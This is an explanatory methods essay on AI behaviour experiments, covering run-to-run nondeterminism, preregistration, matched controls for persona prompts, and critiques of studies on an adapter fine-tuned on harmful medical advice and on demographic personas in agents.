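The same model version can give different answers to the same request. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, asked a judge model to rank candidate solutions to arithmetic problems. They used a temperature of 0, which should make a model always choose the most probable token. When they sent byte-identical requests the next day, the rankings agreed at 0.78, although their plan required 0.99. In a follow-up, agreement was 0.805 on the same day and 0.800 across days, so the delay wasn't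 the cause. The provider's returned metadata stayed constant throughout.

One known cause is that shared servers process many users' requests in batches, and which requests are batched together can slightly change the arithmetic. The candidates in this study were nearly tied, so small changes could easily reorder them. An agent's decision to ask for confirmation may be more stable, but one changed command can alter the rest of an episode.

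If researchers test the persona in March and the control in April, a change the provider made in between could look like a persona effect. They should therefore run the conditions in random order over the same period and repeat the untreated baseline to see how much its results vary.

### What preregistration adds

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues that agent experiments particularly need it because trying another version takes only seconds and costs pennies. Researchers can try many versions and report the one that worked, perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone.

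Vaccaro illustrated the problem with anchoring, in which an initial number pulls later estimates towards it. The test combined nine models, three system prompts (one of them a human-like persona), three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 versions of the experiment. The anchoring index, where 0 means no effect, ranged from below 0 to above 1, and a value above 1 means a stronger effect than people usually show. By choosing which versions to report, a researcher could conclude that models have a human-like anchoring bias or that they have none.

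Researchers using Vaccaro's template commit to the model versions, prompts, main outcome, statistical test and rules for excluding replies. They also report how many prompts they tried in pilots and on which models. If they plan to test several wordings or models, they have to list them all and report every result. For a persona study, they should also register the control texts and the margin for any equivalence test.

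Researchers could still explore first and then register only the version that worked. Vaccaro acknowledges this, and argues that having to disclose pilots makes such deception riskier. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stronger safeguard, registering a test on a model that hasn't been released yet. Researchers can't tune their prompts to a model they can't run. They have to define the qualifying releases precisely enough for an outsider to apply the rule, and state how many invalid replies would make them move on to the next model. A persona effect that fails this test may still have been real in the older model.

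Preregistration doesn't improve a weak design, such as one whose only control is the untreated baseline. A registered threshold may also be unreachable, as it was for Zhu and Zhang. They estimate that a pilot with about 2% of their calls would have revealed this.

### The strongest sentence each result permits

In the table below, two conditions "differ" if the interval for the direct contrast between them excludes zero. Each sentence also needs to name the model, tasks and outcome.

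| Result | Strongest sentence it permits |
|---|---|
| The persona differs from the untreated baseline, and there is no other control | The prompt changed behaviour. |
| The persona differs from length-matched filler | The prompt's content changed behaviour beyond the effect of adding text. |
| The interval for persona minus vocabulary-matched control includes zero and is wide | We can't tell whether the identity adds anything to the words. |
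| An equivalence test places persona minus vocabulary-matched control within a small margin | Any effect of the identity beyond its words is smaller than the margin. |
| The persona differs from a vocabulary-matched control, with one text for each | This persona text changed behaviour more than this control text did. |
| The persona differs from vocabulary-matched controls across several wordings of each, and raters find no identity in the controls | The assigned identity changed behaviour beyond its words. |
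| The persona differs from the average of several mismatched personas | This persona changed behaviour more than the others did on average. |
| The trait adapter differs from the frozen model, and there is no control adapter | Fine-tuning on this data changed behaviour. |
| The trait adapter differs from a control adapter across several seeds | Training on the trait changed behaviour more than training on the control data did. |
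| A judge's scores differ, but the command logs show no clear difference | The agent sounded different. |
| The outcome doesn't change, and the manipulation check fails | The agent did not take on the persona, so its effect remains untested. |

With 400 episodes per condition, the persona's rate is 11 points higher than the filler's (interval 4.8 to 17.2), so the researchers can say that the prompt's content changed behaviour. They can't tell whether the identity adds anything to the effect of the words. It is best to print the interval next to such a statement, as *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* does when it detects no advantage.

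### An adapter trained on harmful medical advice

In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on medical advice that played down symptoms and discouraged timely care. They also trained a placebo adapter with the same configuration on correct medical advice. A program searched each model's replies to 93 urgent scenarios for phrases that recommend immediate care. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

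| Model | Recommended urgent care | Change from the original, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.0% (27 of 93) | – |
| Trained on harmful advice | 10.8% (10 of 93) | −18.3 (−29.0 to −8.6) |
| Trained on correct advice | 36.6% (34 of 93) | +7.5 (−4.3 to 18.3) |

The paper compares the two adapters directly and finds a difference of −25.8 points (interval −37.6 to −14.0). This is good evidence that the quality of the advice mattered, since any general effect of fine-tuning should apply to both adapters.

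The paper also concludes that the placebo rules out generic drift from fine-tuning, which goes too far. Let g be the effect of fine-tuning by itself, h the additional effect of harmful advice and c the additional effect of correct advice. Then

g + h = −18.3

g + c = 7.5

h − c = −25.8

The last line doesn't contain g, so the contrast between the adapters doesn't depend on the effect of fine-tuning itself. If correct advice adds nothing, fine-tuning itself raised the rate by 7.5 points and harmful advice lowered it by 25.8. If correct advice adds 15 points, fine-tuning itself lowered the rate by 7.5 points and harmful advice lowered it by only another 10.8. Correct advice could well raise the rate, because it should tell people with urgent symptoms to get help.

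The placebo's rise of 7.5 points isn't statistically significant, but this doesn't show that fine-tuning is inert. The confidence interval includes a rise of 18.3 points, which is as large as the fall after harmful training and well above the researchers' 10-point threshold for a meaningful shift. An equivalence test with a 10-point margin would fail, since the 90% interval runs from about −2 to 17. The paper's p-values come from one-sided tests, and a test for a fall can't detect a rise of any size. Even a shift of exactly zero could mean that g and c had cancelled out.

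An adapter trained on unrelated text comes closer to measuring g. Ciaperoni and colleagues used one, trained on creative writing, in a separate experiment with Llama-3.1-8B. The original model recommended urgent care in 46.2% of the scenarios. Training on creative writing raised this to 48.4%, while training on harmful advice lowered it to 2.2%. There is little doubt that the harmful content caused the drop in this larger model.

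That experiment mainly tested how the models respond to more alarming wording. The researchers added "but it's probably something serious" to every scenario. This significantly raised the original model's rate (interval 2.2 to 17.2 points), but neither adapted model's rate rose significantly. Since the creative-writing adapter, which served as the placebo, also responded weakly, they conclude that harmful training wasn't specifically responsible for the loss of sensitivity. The placebo result does weaken the harmful-training explanation, but the difference between the two adapters' responses has an interval of −12.9 to 7.5 points, which is too wide to show that they responded alike.

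The model trained on harmful advice may not have lost any sensitivity. The middle of the original model's interval is a rise of about 10 points, which from 46.2% multiplies the odds of recommending urgent care by about 1.5. The same change in odds would take the harmful model from 2.2% to 3.2%, the rate the researchers observed. Its smaller rise in percentage points could therefore be a floor effect, since it rarely recommended urgent care to begin with.

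### Its reporting standard

Three of the ten requirements the paper proposes for explaining why a model's behaviour changed are especially relevant to matched controls. Specificity means using placebos to separate the intervention's effect from generic drift. Traceability means linking each claim to the data, prompts and settings behind it. The third is to state claims clearly and distinguish correlations from evidence based on interventions.

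Ciaperoni and colleagues apply the requirements in a "transition report" on the harmful adapter. In it, they identify the models, give the scores with intervals, label several findings as correlational and list open questions, such as when the change appeared during training. They present the report as a candidate standard, not as proof of legal compliance.

The format is useful but leaves some gaps. The report gives a range over three training seeds for the harmful adapter (8.6% to 10.8%) but only one rate for the placebo. It lists known limitations of the judge model but not of the keyword search, which could miss urgent advice in unexpected wording.

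Labelling the evidence also doesn't ensure that the conclusion fits it. In one test, the researchers replaced the harmful model's internal state at one layer with the original model's, which raised the harmful model's rate from 10.8% to 22.6%. The same replacement lowered the placebo's rate from 36.6% to 28.0%, though not significantly. The researchers take the lack of an increase in the placebo as confirmation that the effect is specific to the harmful shift. But both rates moved towards the original model's 29.0%, as we might expect after inserting the original's state into any adapted model.

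The main comparison supports the claim that training this model on harmful medical advice made it recommend urgent care less often than training it on correct advice did.

### Demographic personas in agents

Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, gave agents 23 personas based on gender, race or origin, religion, or profession. They tested three models on household tasks, online shopping, a card game, operating-system commands and database queries. They report performance losses of up to 26.2% and describe them as "attributable solely to persona assignments".

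The study's only control was an untreated baseline. To assign a persona, the researchers added two messages before the task, one telling the model who it now was and a scripted reply in which the model offered to answer questions. The baseline omitted both, so a difference from it could come from the identity, the extra text, or the scripted offer, which suits a chatbot better than an agent playing a card game. The study had no neutral version of the two messages and did not control for length or vocabulary.

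With 23 personas, five tasks and three models, there are 345 possible comparisons with a baseline. The largest drop among those the researchers examined was for DeepSeek-V3 in the card game, where the score fell from 71.2 to 45.0 when the persona was "from Africa", a loss of 26.2 points, or 37% of the baseline score.

The paper gives exact scores for the six race and origin personas, which account for 90 of the comparisons. The table below counts how many of these scores were below, equal to or above the baseline. The task counts come from the test sets that Liu, Yu and colleagues describe in *AgentBench* (2023). Cao and colleagues don't say how many tasks they used, but their household, operating-system and database scores are consistent with test sets of 50, 144 and 300 tasks.

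| Task | Tasks in test set | Below / equal / above baseline | Largest change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 20 | 17 / 0 / 1 | 26.2 |
| Household | 50 | 5 / 4 / 9 | 6.0 |
| Operating system | 144 | 6 / 4 / 8 | 6.3 |
| Shopping | 200 | 6 / 1 / 11 | 3.0 |
| Database | 300 | 14 / 1 / 3 | 2.7 |

Outside the card game, 31 scores were below the baseline, 31 were above it and 10 were equal to it. These results don't support a general claim that personas make agents perform worse.

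Cao and colleagues conclude that strategic tasks are more vulnerable to personas than technical ones. But the largest changes also tend to occur in the tasks with the smallest test sets, where scores vary most by chance. They report no intervals, significance tests or repeated runs that could show whether the type of task or chance explains the pattern.

Chance is a weaker explanation for the overall pattern in the card game. The six personas lowered the average score by 10.8 points in GPT-4o-mini, 12.3 in DeepSeek-V3 and 13.6 in Qwen3-235B. The comparisons within each model share one baseline, so chance could produce this pattern only if all three baselines were unusually high. The two added messages could explain the overall drop without any effect of race or origin, but they can't easily explain why DeepSeek-V3 scored above its baseline with the Jewish and Chinese Traditional personas.

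The evidence about any single persona is weak. The average drop for all six personas in that model was 12.3 points, which leaves 13.9 of the 26.2 points specific to being "from Africa". Part of that remainder is probably due to selecting the largest drop. If each comparison had a standard error of 10 points, which is plausible given how much the six scores vary within each model, the largest of the 69 card-game drops would typically be about 20 points even if no persona had an effect. The ranking of the personas also changes between models. The White persona scored best of the six in DeepSeek-V3 and worst in Qwen3-235B.

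The paper's interpretation of its gender results rests on very few tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, the baseline agent succeeded on 26 of 50 household tasks. Success was 88% of that baseline with a male persona, 108% with a female one and 112% with a non-binary one, or about 23, 28 and 29 tasks. The researchers link the male persona's lower score to stereotypes about domestic competence, but it reflects only about three more failures than the baseline.

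The evidence supports the claim that adding these persona messages generally lowered card-game scores in the three models tested. To attribute the drop to demographic identity, the researchers would need to compare the personas with a neutral role, such as "participant", assigned through the same two messages, over many more games and several baseline runs. They should also report how the games ended, separating normal endings from invalid formats, invalid actions and running out of turns, as Liu and colleagues do. This would help show whether an agent with a persona chose worse moves or failed to make valid ones.
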